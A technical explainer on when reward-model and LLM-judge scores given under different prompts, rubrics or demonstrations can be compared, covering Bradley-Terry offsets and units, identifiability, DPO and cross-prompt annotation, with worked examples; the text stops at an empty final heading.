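# Comparing Reward Scores Given Under Different Contexts

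## Reward scores, judging contexts and what a comparison requires

A reward model is a neural network trained to rate the quality of a response to a prompt with a single number. An LLM judge is a general large language model (LLM) prompted to grade a response or compare several, without special training for the task. Both stand in for human raters, who are slow and expensive. Their scores depend on the response and on its context, which is everything else in the scorer's input, such as the question, the grading instructions, any worked examples and any rival responses. A cross-context comparison compares scores given under different contexts, and it is sound only if equal scores mean the same thing in each.

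Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual way to build a reward model, which is to take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs one number, and train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a human has marked one response as better. LLM judges came into wide use after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time.

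### What the scores are for

The simplest use of reward scores is best-of-N sampling. A language model writes N responses to one prompt, the scorer rates each, and the user receives the top one. Rejection sampling is similar, but developers then train the language model on the selected responses, so they must decide how to select them. Lambert gives an example with five prompts, four responses to each, and scores between 0.2 and 0.9. One method keeps the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Another keeps the five highest-scoring responses overall, which include two to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best score is 0.6. If the scorer rates responses to the fifth prompt 0.2 lower than equally good responses to the other prompts, the second method discards a response at least as good as four of the five it keeps.

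In reinforcement learning, the score becomes a reward. The model in training writes responses, the scorer rates them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For open-ended tasks, the reward often comes from a rubric, a written set of criteria for scoring a response. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a judge marks each criterion as present or absent, and the reward calculation compares the total weight of the criteria present with the highest total the rubric allows. The paper also calls for rewards to account for the number of criteria a prompt has, because prompts with long rubrics tend to be harder. This implies that earning the same fraction of the available points on two rubrics need not be an equal achievement. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces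 the sum of points with a statistical model that infers quality from the pattern of verdicts, but the inferred quality is still specific to the rubric.

A third use is filtering. Developers set a threshold and discard every training example that scores below it, or have a product withhold any answer that does.

Finally, benchmarks average scores into a result for a whole model. Zheng and colleagues' MT-bench has 80 two-turn questions. GPT-4 grades every turn out of ten, and the result is the mean of the 160 grades. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, averages scores from 1 to 5 over ten questions per prompt and then over prompts, separately for each dimension of quality. It drops prompts to which a dimension does not apply, so the averages for two dimensions can come from different prompts.

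### What a context contains

Five parts of a context can differ between two scores:

- The prompt. One MT-bench item asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and another for the value of f(2), and an 8 on either adds the same amount to the average.
- The rubric. One rubric for a summary might ask only for the main point, while another also demands every name and date.
- Demonstrations, which are worked or scored examples in the scorer's input. When Zheng and colleagues added three sample judgments to GPT-4's prompt, the share of cases in which its verdict survived a swap in the order of two answers rose from 65.0% to 77.5%.
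- A reference answer. In the same study GPT-4 accepted a wrong solution in 14 of 20 trials on math questions, and in only 3 of 20 once its prompt included a solution that it had worked out beforehand.
- Other candidates. A competent essay may earn an 8 alone and a 6 next to a brilliant one.

The parts of a judging context, such as the question and the rubric, often change together. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) discusses two benchmarks, HealthBench and ResearchQA, that have a separate set of criteria for each item, so changing the question also changes the rubric. The paper adds that even a single criterion has its own context, because when a judge checks several criteria at once, its verdict on each one shifts with the others on the list, even though the response stays the same.

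### Scoring alone and judging in pairs

In pointwise scoring, the judge rates one response on its own, for example from 1 to 9. In pairwise judging, it sees two responses together and says which is better. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) also tests a hybrid, in which the judge sees both responses and scores each one.

Pairwise comparison and pointwise scoring both have drawbacks. The number of pairs grows quickly (ten responses make 45), and judges have biases when they compare, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. Pointwise scoring needs fewer judgments, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it can miss small differences and that absolute scores are likely to fluctuate more than pairwise results if the judge model changes. Still, *RealMath-Eval* (2026) counts grading and educational feedback among the applications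 that require absolute judgments. A student's solution needs a mark even when there is no other solution to compare it with.

The Bradley-Terry model connects scores with pairwise choices. It assumes that each response has a score *r*, and that the chance of preferring response *i* to response *j* depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

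The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. With equal scores, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred; a one-point lead raises that to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. The most common kind of reward model learns its scores by fitting this formula to human choices. A response's score does not depend on which alternatives were available, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the model's limitations. When an LLM judge has several candidates in its prompt, the score it gives one may depend on the others.

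### Offset, unit and quality

Suppose response A scores 7 under a lenient rubric and response B scores 6 under a strict one. Whether A is the better response depends on three things that the two numbers leave open. A simple model of a score makes them explicit:

$$s = a_c + \frac{q}{u_c}$$

The score is *s*, and *q* is the quality of the response relative to an average response. The offset *a* is the amount that context *c* adds to every score, regardless of quality. The unit *u* is the difference in quality that one point represents in that context.

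The first difference to account for is the offset, the score an average response earns under each rubric. If one point means the same under both rubrics (*u* = 1), and the offset is 6 under the lenient rubric and 4 under the strict one, then A's score of 7 is one point above average and B's score of 6 is two points above. B is therefore better despite its lower score. If the offsets were 5.5 and 5 instead, A would be better.

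Equal offsets are not enough either. Suppose an average response earns 5 under both rubrics, but a point represents half a step of quality under the lenient rubric and two steps under the strict one. A is two points above average, which equals one step of quality, while B is one point above average, which equals two steps. B again comes out ahead, this time only because the two rubrics use different units.

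The last requirement is that both scores measure the same quality. If the lenient rubric rewards a friendly tone and the strict one rewards factual accuracy, adjusting *a* or *u* won't show which response is better, because the scores have no common *q*.

Psychometrics, the study of tests and measurement, already makes these distinctions. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) gives the standard definition of measurement invariance, which is that people with the same level of a trait must have the same distribution of scores whatever group they belong to. The same requirement can be applied to reward scores by replacing groups with contexts. A weaker form, metric invariance, requires the slopes that link trait to score to be equal across groups but lets the intercepts vary. In the terms used here, the contexts share a unit but can have different offsets. A two-point improvement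 then means the same in both contexts, but a score of 7 may not.

Such differences can be large in essay grading. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compares human scores with those of twelve LLM judges on 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scored from 0 to 1000. The study varied the judge and kept the context the same, so it does not measure the effect of context, but an offset between contexts would affect score comparisons in the same way. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe 189 points below. Yet all twelve correlated with the human scores about equally well, between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged, so the usual check on a judge does not detect offsets.

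The units differed too. Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays that two trained raters had marked. On two sets, all eleven judges tested compressed the scale, scoring weak essays more generously than strong ones relative to the human marks. The third set showed no such effect, and the fourth showed the reverse. Adding the same constant to every score does not correct compression.

Establishing that a judge measures the intended quality is harder. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires a valid judge to keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and to change its verdict when a small edit alters that quality. The seven judges tested did well on the first condition (0.945) and poorly on the second (0.319). Classifiers that read only the surface form of the responses also reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public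 datasets. Scores from two contexts may therefore partly reflect something other than the quality both rubrics name, even if the scores are stable.

### What each use needs

Picking the best of several responses to one prompt under one rubric depends only on the order of the scores, because they all share an offset and a unit, whatever these are. For the same reason, *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) can derive pairwise preferences from pointwise rubric scores, provided the same rubric applies to both responses. If each response has its own rubric or demonstration, the scores are no longer guaranteed to share an offset and a unit, so picking the best response depends on all three requirements.

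At the other extreme, a global threshold compares every response with one fixed number. In Sunkavalli's study, a pass mark of 600 under one of the severe judges wrongly failed 56% of all essays, measured against the human scores. Using 100 human-scored essays to correct that judge's average offset cut wrong failures to 10% but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%. About a quarter of the essays were still misclassified, so the offset explained most of the errors but not all of them.

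Benchmark averages are an intermediate case. If two models answer the same prompts under the same contexts, each prompt's offset enters both averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Differences in the prompts' units remain, so a prompt where small differences in quality produce large differences in score affects the ranking more. *WorldJen* also reports a rating that avoids this weighting. It compares six models prompt by prompt, counts the higher score as a win, and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the 750 results, so only the order within each prompt matters.

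Reinforcement learning resembles the benchmark case. Many methods use group normalization, which subtracts the mean score of a group of responses from each response's score and often divides by the group's standard deviation. The gaps between scores within a group still matter, because a response that scores far above the others is reinforced more strongly than one that scores slightly above them.

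| Use | Same offset? | Same unit? | Same quality measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of several responses to one prompt, under one context | Holds automatically | Holds automatically | Holds automatically |
| Ranking models by their average on identical prompts and contexts | Not needed | Needed for prompts to count equally | Needed for the average to have one meaning |
| Reinforcement learning that subtracts each group's mean, one context per group | Not needed | Needed for prompts to count equally, unless training also rescales each group | Needed for training to have one goal |
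| Best responses picked from many prompts | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| One threshold for all prompts or rubrics | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Comparing averages over different prompts or rubrics | Needed | Needed | Needed |

### Four views

Researchers and practitioners differ on how far real scores meet these requirements. Some hold that scores mean something only within one context. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, warns that a reward's absolute value has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning, and fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to pairs that share a prompt does not determine each prompt's offset. Others hold that one scorer gives one scale, so its scores are comparable across contexts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) supports this view, finding no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to responses that share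 a prompt. A more cautious position is to compare only responses to the same prompt and to use only each response's standing in that group. A fourth view is that scores from different contexts become comparable after conversion to a common scale. This can be done by calibration, which maps scores to an outside standard such as human ratings, or with anchors, which are responses or criteria of known standing that the scorer rates under several contexts.

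## The case that scores mean something only within one context

The view that reward scores mean something only within one context starts from how reward models are trained. They usually learn from pairs of responses that share a context, and adding the same amount to both scores in a pair doesn't change the Bradley-Terry prediction. An offset shared by all the scores in a context therefore has no effect on the training loss, so a low loss is no evidence that the offset is right.

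### Why training leaves the offsets open

Let *x* be the prompt, *c* the rest of the context, *y⁺* the response that the annotator preferred and *y⁻* the other one. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,c,y^+) - r(x,c,y^-)\big)$$

Now choose any function *f(x,c)* that depends on the prompt and context but not on the response, and add it to every score, so that *r′ = r + f*. The difference between the new scores is

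$$[r(x,c,y^+) + f(x,c)] - [r(x,c,y^-) + f(x,c)] = r(x,c,y^+) - r(x,c,y^-)$$

The two responses share a prompt and a context, so the same *f* is added to both scores and cancels. The predicted preference and the loss stay the same. This holds for every possible pair, so collecting more pairs of the same kind does not help. The function *f* can add nothing under one context and 40 points under another.

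A small example has two contexts with two responses each:

| Response | Original score | Score after adding 3 in context B |
|---|---|---|
| Context A, better response | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Context A, worse response | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Context B, better response | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Context B, worse response | -0.5 | 2.5 |

In both columns, the two responses within each context are one point apart, which implies a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the better one. The two sets of scores therefore fit any collection of within-context judgments equally well, but they rank responses differently across contexts. A's best response scores 1.5 points higher than B's best in the original scores. After the shift it scores 1.5 points lower, and B's worse response also scores higher than every response in A.

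In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an offset that depends on the prompt alone, and prove that equivalent functions imply the same preferences. Their lemma also covers the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of several responses, so asking annotators to rank ten answers to a prompt instead of two still doesn't determine the offset.

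The usual tests of a reward model also fail to detect when all of a prompt's scores shift by the same amount. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that common benchmarks compare responses only within a prompt. It shows that choosing a suitable shift for each prompt can set the between-prompt share of score variance to any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1, without changing the loss, the pairwise accuracy or any within-prompt ranking.

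The cancellation also appears in the network's gradients. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) writes the score as a weighted sum of the network's final-layer features plus a constant. The loss gradient for the weights is proportional to the difference between the two responses' features. The constant cancels, so the loss gives it no gradient. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes each prompt as having a Bradley-Terry model with its own parameters, and the reward model as merging these models into a single function. On that description, a dataset with 10,000 prompts contains 10,000 scales, and the pairs do not determine how the scales' zeros line up.

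### Why the unit can differ too

One point of score may also stand for different amounts of quality. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, set out the usual derivation of the Bradley-Terry formula: an annotator perceives each response's reward plus some random noise, and picks whichever response seems better. The formula follows if the noise always has the same spread. Suppose instead that the spread *s* depends on the context. Then

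$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{q_i - q_j}{s_c}\right)$$

where *q* is quality. A reward model that fits these choices learns the quality gap divided by the noise, so the noise sets the unit.

The same difference in quality can produce different score gaps under different rubrics. If two responses differ by one step of quality, annotators using a precise rubric with noise of 0.5 choose the better one 88% of the time, and the model learns a gap of two points. Under a vague rubric with noise of 2, they choose it 62% of the time, and the model learns a gap of half a point. Similarly, two answers to an arithmetic question may get a large gap because everyone notices a minor slip, while two poems that differ greatly may get a small gap because tastes diverge.

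Fang and colleagues prove that a model cannot also learn the noise from preferences alone. If the model predicts both a mean reward and a spread for each response, multiplying both by the same positive number leaves every preference probability unchanged. If each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, the multiplier can differ for each prompt without changing those probabilities.

Even within one context, the size of the gap between two scores depends on the assumed noise. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that noisy comparisons can be more informative than perfect ones, because error-free choices show only which option is preferred, while errors of the Bradley-Terry kind also show how far apart the two options are. They add that many other kinds of noise do not have this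 property.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers annotators whose sensitivity varies from pair to pair. Any scores that put each pair in the right order can then reproduce the observed choices, given suitable sensitivities. Ignoring the variation can even reverse the order of a pair. Suppose annotators prefer J to K and J to L 52.5% of the time each, and K to L 62% of the time. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit with equal numbers of comparisons gives J about 0.27, K about 0.33 and L zero. K ranks first, although a majority prefers J to each of the others. Scores from the same context may therefore still not be comparable, because the fit also assumes that sensitivity is the same for every pair.

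### Why an open offset is often harmless

Reinforcement learning from a reward model usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a number β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the model as it was before this stage. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to this problem:

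$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

The best policy π* takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by an exponential of the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Adding *f* to every reward for a prompt multiplies both the numerator and the sum in the denominator by *e* to the power *f*/β, so the factor cancels and leaves π* unchanged.

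In context B of the example, let β be 1 and let the reference model be equally likely to give either response. The original scores of 0.5 and -0.5 produce weights of 1.65 and 0.61, so the trained model gives the better response 73% of the time. After the shift the weights are 33.1 and 12.2, and the share is still 73%. This is an example of the second lemma in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which is that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy.

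DPO, the method that paper is named after, relies on the same freedom. It skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on preference pairs, using β times the log of the ratio between the trained and reference probabilities as an implicit reward. This selects one reward function from each equivalence class, which fixes a zero for every prompt. A response scores zero when the trained model is exactly as likely to write it as the reference model is. But this zero comes from the requirement that probabilities sum to one, and it gives no information about whether the answers to one prompt are better than the answers to another.

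This result concerns only the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues warn that without a term to normalize the rewards for each prompt, the updates leading to the optimum can have high variance and make learning unstable, so developers subtract a baseline, as in group normalization. Differences in units between contexts do not cancel, even at the optimum. If one context doubles every gap between scores, the effect on its prompt is the same as halving β, and the probability of the better response in the example rises from 73% to 88%.

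### When the context depends on the response

The cancellation needs one offset for all responses to a prompt. Suppose that a scorer rates each response *y* next to a demonstration chosen to resemble it, or under a rubric written for it. The context is now *c(y)*, and the optimal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{q(x,y)/\beta}\, e^{f(x,\,c(y))/\beta}$$

The last factor differs from one response to the next, so it no longer cancels. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two equally good responses, but the context of one adds a point to its score. With β at 1, the trained model gives that response 73% of the time, when it should do so 50% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds in its favor are about 22,000 to 1. Best-of-N sampling also fails, because it always picks the response with the extra point. Subtracting the group's average score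 does not help, because it shifts both scores by the same amount and leaves the one-point gap between them.

A reward model trained only on pairs that share a context may or may not give scores that can be compared across contexts. Its training loss would be the same in either case.

### Which uses can tolerate the ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues call a reward function partially identifiable when several reward functions fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. They consider this ambiguity tolerable for a given application if all of those functions lead to the same result.

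Finding the optimal KL-regularized policy passes this test when each prompt has one context, but applying a global threshold does not. In the example, a threshold of 1.5 keeps one of the four responses under the original scores and three after the shift, although the data support both sets of scores equally.

Comparisons within contexts determine the scores up to one free number per context if the noise is the same in every context, and up to two if the noise can vary. Scores from different contexts may still be comparable, but a good fit to these comparisons is not evidence that they are.

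### The objection from a shared network

A real reward model scores all prompts with one network rather than storing a separate number for each, so *f* can only be a function that this network produces. This sharing is the reason for using a network, because, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes, a shared reward function allows predictions for prompts and responses that were not in the training data. If similar prompts pass through the same weights, their offsets should be similar too. This is the most serious objection to the first view, and there is evidence for it.

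Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, tested whether a language model's average reward on a prompt can be predicted from the prompt alone. They point out that it need not be predictable, because the average includes the arbitrary offset. They took 4,000 prompts, sampled 32 responses to each from five language models, and fitted a linear predictor to a numerical representation of the prompt. With one of their three reward models, the predictor explained between 46% and 59% of the variance on held-out prompts, depending on the language model. They speculate that training on many prompts with few responses each may push a network towards a single scale, or that some responses, such as refusals, score low whatever the prompt.

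However, offsets can be predictable without being equal across prompts. A reward model that added two points only on coding questions, for example, would have a predictable bias. The paper's main application, sending each prompt to the language model with the highest predicted reward, can't show whether the offsets are equal, because every candidate model gets the same prompt and the offset cancels.

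Modrzejewski and Radzikowski come closer to a test, because they compare reward scores with human ratings across prompts. Their results point both ways. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated responses, human ratings show essentially no variation between prompts, but between 34% and 64% of the variance in six reward models' scores lies there. Much of that looks like offset. (The derivation above does not apply to LLM judges that simply write down a grade, but two of those, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, show similar shares of 46% and 50%.)

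On the older HelpSteer set, where prompts differ in average human rating, the scores partly reflect those differences. Subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from separate reference responses, made the top 30% of the pooled responses worse for all six models. For the three models trained only on pairs, the drop was 0.15 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. So a shared network can learn something about quality across prompts that its training loss doesn't require. The match is loose, though, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.58 across prompts between the models' average scores and average human ratings.

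Proponents of the first view reply that no term in the loss depends on this alignment, so nothing corrects it where it is poor. A training experiment in the same paper supports them, because sharing a network did not align scores across prompts as well as adding human ratings did. The experiment compared otherwise identical models trained with and without a term that pulls the average score for each prompt towards its average human rating. Without the term, the loss ignores per-prompt offsets, as the Bradley-Terry loss does. At the larger of two model sizes, the model trained without the term was slightly better at ordering responses within a prompt (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%), but the responses it selected from the whole pool had ratings 0.12 points lower on average.

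A training term that depends on offsets does not make scores comparable across prompts if it contains no information about quality. Hong and colleagues penalize the squared average score of each training batch to keep scores from becoming extreme. Because a batch mixes many prompts, the penalty also pulls the average score of every pair towards zero. This aligns the scales by convention, as if the two responses to one prompt were on average as good as the two responses to any other.

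### What would identify the offsets

The missing information is a comparison between responses from different contexts. Suppose annotators compare the best response in A with the best response in B. The original scores predict that A's response wins 82% of the time, and the shifted scores predict 18%. A modest number of these judgments would show which set of scores is wrong.

With more than two contexts, comparisons fix every offset relative to the others only if they link all the contexts, directly or through other contexts. Two contexts are directly linked when annotators have compared a response from one with a response from the other. Connecting 10,000 contexts takes at least 9,999 direct links. If the contexts form two connected groups with no link between them, each group has a consistent scale, but the offset between the groups can still take any value.

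Once everything is connected, only one constant remains undetermined, and it shifts all scores equally without affecting any comparison. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) removes it in the standard way, by requiring the scores to sum to zero. Skalse and colleagues prove a matching result for sequences of actions, where starting states correspond to prompts. When the comparisons include sequences with different starting states, the comparisons determine each sequence's total reward up to one constant shared by all starting states.

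The condition is a minimum, and it assumes unlimited judgments for each link. With real data, errors add up along a chain of links. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.2 points, the estimated offset between two contexts 100 links apart has a standard error of 2 points. Adding more links between contexts reduces this error. If the noise also differs between contexts, each new context has two unknowns, its offset and its unit. One link gives only one equation, so each new context needs at least two links.

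Some other kinds of data can also fix the offsets between contexts. Human ratings on a common scale do this because a model trained to predict them is penalized for any shift away from them. Fang and colleagues prove that labels placing responses above or below two fixed quality thresholds identify both the reward and the noise.

Linking scores across contexts also requires a meaningful comparison. A judge would have to decide whether one prompt received a better answer than another, or whether one response meets its rubric better than another response meets a different rubric. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* investigates training on cross-prompt pairs, but the usual preference dataset contains none, so it doesn't link any two prompts.

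## The case that one scorer gives one scale

A reward model applies the same weights to every prompt and response, so the same function produces every score. Sun, Shen and Ton build on this in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, concluding that annotators can compare answers to different prompts as freely as answers to the same prompt, and that doing so improves training. Such comparisons would also provide information about each prompt's offset, which same-prompt pairs lack. The argument's weak point is that people may not be able to judge an answer to one question against an answer to another.

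### One function for every prompt

The argument starts from how few comparisons a reward model gets for each response. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between answers from two anonymous language models, ranks those models with the Bradley-Terry model. It had 130 language models and more than 1.7 million votes, or over 26,000 comparisons per model. In a preference dataset, each response typically appears in a single comparison, so N responses have only N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. A reward model therefore can't estimate each response's score separately and has to predict scores from features the responses share.

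The features come from an embedding, a list of numbers Ψ(x,y) that represents the prompt *x* and response *y* together. If reward is a function *r* of this list, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

$$P\big((x_1,y_1) \succ (x_2,y_2)\big) = \sigma\big(r(\Psi(x_1,y_1)) - r(\Psi(x_2,y_2))\big)$$

The two prompts in the formula can differ. Sun, Shen and Ton prove that, given enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth true reward, a neural network's scores converge to the true reward up to a single additive constant shared by all prompts. However, their theorem averages the error over the kinds of pairs that annotators compare. If the two responses in each pair always answer the same prompt, the theorem guarantees convergence only for score differences between responses to the same prompt.

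Sharing a function can still restrain the offsets, as a simple linear model shows. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, and one feature records whether the prompt is about code. That feature cancels in same-prompt pairs, so training doesn't change its weight, and if the weight starts at zero, code prompts get no bonus from it. But length differs between responses to the same prompt. If training on essay prompts gives length a positive weight, short code answers will score low as a group, even if their length has no bearing on their quality. Comparisons between prompts work well when the same features make an answer good on all of them.

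### Order consistency

Sun, Shen and Ton do not ask for exact scores. Their condition, order consistency, is that for any two prompt-response pairs

$$(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)(r_1 - r_2) > 0$$

where *r̂* is the learned score and *r* the true reward. The product is positive when both differences have the same sign, so the learned scores must rank the two responses as the true reward does, whether or not they answer the same prompt. This makes the learned score a strictly increasing function of the true reward.

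Order consistency rules out any offset large enough to put two responses in the wrong order, but the size of a unit can still vary along the scale. Suppose one language model's answers to two prompts have true rewards of 0 and 4, and a second model's answers both have 2.5. The second model has the higher average, 2.5 against 2. Cubing every reward keeps all the answers in order but gives the first model the higher average, 32 against 15.6. Order-consistent scores are enough to pick the best answers from a pool of many prompts, but not to compare averages.

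Since nobody observes the true reward, training can only maximize agreement with annotators. The paper proves that near-complete agreement implies order consistency for most pairs, but the proof requires more than 85% agreement. If annotators label only two thirds of pairs correctly, even a perfect reward model agrees with them only two thirds of the time, so the guarantee does not apply.

The paper also proposes an alternative to the Bradley-Terry loss, a classifier that predicts from a single response whether it won its comparison. The score is the log-odds of winning. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, the classifier's loss changes when every score for a prompt shifts by the same amount. But if both responses in each pair answer the same prompt, each pair has one win and one loss, so the average win rate is 50% on every prompt, whether its answers are all excellent or all poor. The classifier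 then learns how a response compares with other answers to its own prompt. With cross-prompt pairs, a response can be compared with one from anywhere in the dataset, so a prompt with excellent answers can have a win rate far above 50%, and the score reflects how a response compares with those across the dataset.

### Why cross-prompt labels could be more accurate

The main theoretical argument for cross-prompt annotation is about label accuracy. People find it easier to choose between two responses that differ a lot in quality. Sun, Shen and Ton model the probability of a correct label as σ(β|Δr|), where Δr is the gap in true reward and β is the annotator's sensitivity. At β = 0 the annotator guesses at random, and as β grows the probability of a correct label approaches 1.

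Suppose the rewards of the answers to one prompt follow a normal distribution with variance *v*. For pairs drawn at random, the paper reports that annotators label 67.5% correctly when β²*v* is 1 and 77.8% when it is 4. (These figures are too low. They fit a gap with variance *v*, but the gap between two independent answers has variance 2*v*, as in the paper's own density formula, and that gives about 72.5% and 83%. The slip does not affect the argument.)

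Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in reward than answers to the same prompt, because prompts also vary in how good their answers are on average. If these averages are normally distributed with variance *w*, a cross-prompt pair behaves like a same-prompt pair with variance *v* + *w*. When *w* is three times *v*, switching to cross-prompt pairs has the same effect as raising β²*v* from 1 to 4. The paper's more general theorem shows that cross-prompt labels are on average at least as accurate as same-prompt labels if rewards have a symmetric distribution with one peak and accuracy rises with the reward gap at a diminishing rate.

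But a label that is more often correct can still carry less information. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one comparison gives about the size of the reward gap is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the first response wins. This is 0.25 for equal responses, 0.20 for a gap of one point and 0.02 for a gap of four. When one response is far better, almost every comparison has the same result, which reveals little about the size of the gap. The paper's own convergence result favors comparisons between responses with fairly similar rewards, which counts against the case for wide gaps.

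### What cross-prompt training achieved

Sun, Shen and Ton tested the idea with six language models: three open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and a fine-tuned version of each. The prompts came from two public Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They simulated human annotators by taking an existing reward model's scores as the true rewards and adding random errors according to the formula above, with β set to 1. They trained reward models on 40,000 labelled pairs, with the two answers either from the same prompt or drawn from the whole dataset. Each trained model then chose the best of many responses to new prompts, and they measured how much this improved the true reward.

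Cross-prompt training did better, often by a large margin. To find out why, the team ran a second experiment in which they ranked ten responses to each prompt and built same-prompt pairs from either the middle two or the best and worst. Same-prompt training on the middle two often produced reward models that were no help in choosing responses, and cross-prompt pairs improved them substantially. The advantage of cross-prompt pairs shrank when the same-prompt pairs used the best and worst responses, though adding them did no evident harm. Randomly drawn same-prompt pairs differed about as little as the middle two, so ordinary preference data probably has the same lack of contrast.

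These results support the single-function view indirectly. Networks trained on comparisons between prompts learned to rank answers within a prompt, which could hardly happen if each prompt had its own unrelated standard of quality. The results do not show that scores are comparable across prompts, because choosing the best response to one prompt doesn't require that.

### Can people compare answers to different questions?

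The simulated annotator did not have this difficulty because it already had a score for every response. If the reward model behind it was trained on same-prompt pairs, those pairs did not determine its offsets either, and the new models copied them.

The theorem also assumes that annotators are equally sensitive whether or not two answers share a prompt, which seems optimistic. In the example where *w* is three times *v*, the gain in accuracy disappears if comparing across prompts halves β. If *w* equals *v*, a 29% drop in β is enough. Measuring β for human annotators on both kinds of pairs would show whether the assumption holds, and the experiment would be fairly cheap.

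Shared bias is a more serious problem than lower sensitivity. The paper assumes that the difference in an annotator's bias towards the two responses averages to zero for every pair. An annotator's preference for a topic cancels in a same-prompt pair, but not in a cross-prompt pair. If most annotators find medical answers more impressive than cooking answers, the reward model learns a bonus for medical prompts, and collecting more labels only makes the estimate of that bonus more precise. Cross-prompt comparisons do determine the offsets, but those offsets include the annotators' shared tastes.

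The question annotators answer may also be ambiguous. Suppose one user asks for 17 × 6 and gets 102, while another asks for a review of a lease and gets a useful memo with one mistake. Annotators who judge how completely an answer meets its request will prefer the first answer, and those who judge practical value may prefer the second. Either standard could support a scale, so the instructions need to specify which one to use. Sun, Shen and Ton discuss a related method, relative preference optimization, that compares answers to identical or similar questions and weights the comparisons by similarity. Two lease reviews are easier to compare than a lease review and a sum, but restricting comparisons this way leaves fewer links between distant topics.

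### Within-prompt accuracy and pooled accuracy

Most reward model benchmarks can't show whether any of this works, because they compare responses only within a prompt. In the earlier example, the good and bad answers scored 2.0 and 1.0 on one prompt, and 0.5 and -0.5 on the other. The good answer scores higher on both prompts, so within-prompt accuracy is 100%. Pooling the answers gives four good-bad pairs, but only three are in the right order, because the bad answer with 1.0 outscores the good answer with 0.5.

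Pooled accuracy in this sense is ROC-AUC, a standard measure for classifiers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen good answer scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, here 75%. With one good and one bad answer to each of 1,000 prompts, there are a million good-bad pairs, and a within-prompt benchmark checks 1,000 of them. If every good answer beats its bad counterpart by one point, within-prompt accuracy is 100%, but pooled accuracy depends on how much the per-prompt offsets vary. If the offsets are normally distributed, pooled accuracy is about 76% when their standard deviation is 1 and about 59% when it is 3.

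Some ROC-AUC figures don't test a common scale. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, sampled 32 responses to each prompt from one language model and automatically checked whether each was correct. Before calculating the ROC curve, they rescaled the scores for each prompt so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. In the example above, this turns the four scores into 1, 0, 1 and 0, and pooled accuracy rises from 75% to 100%. The measure combines responses to different prompts only after removing the differences in offset that a test of raw scores would need to keep.

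### Learning a scale from user reactions

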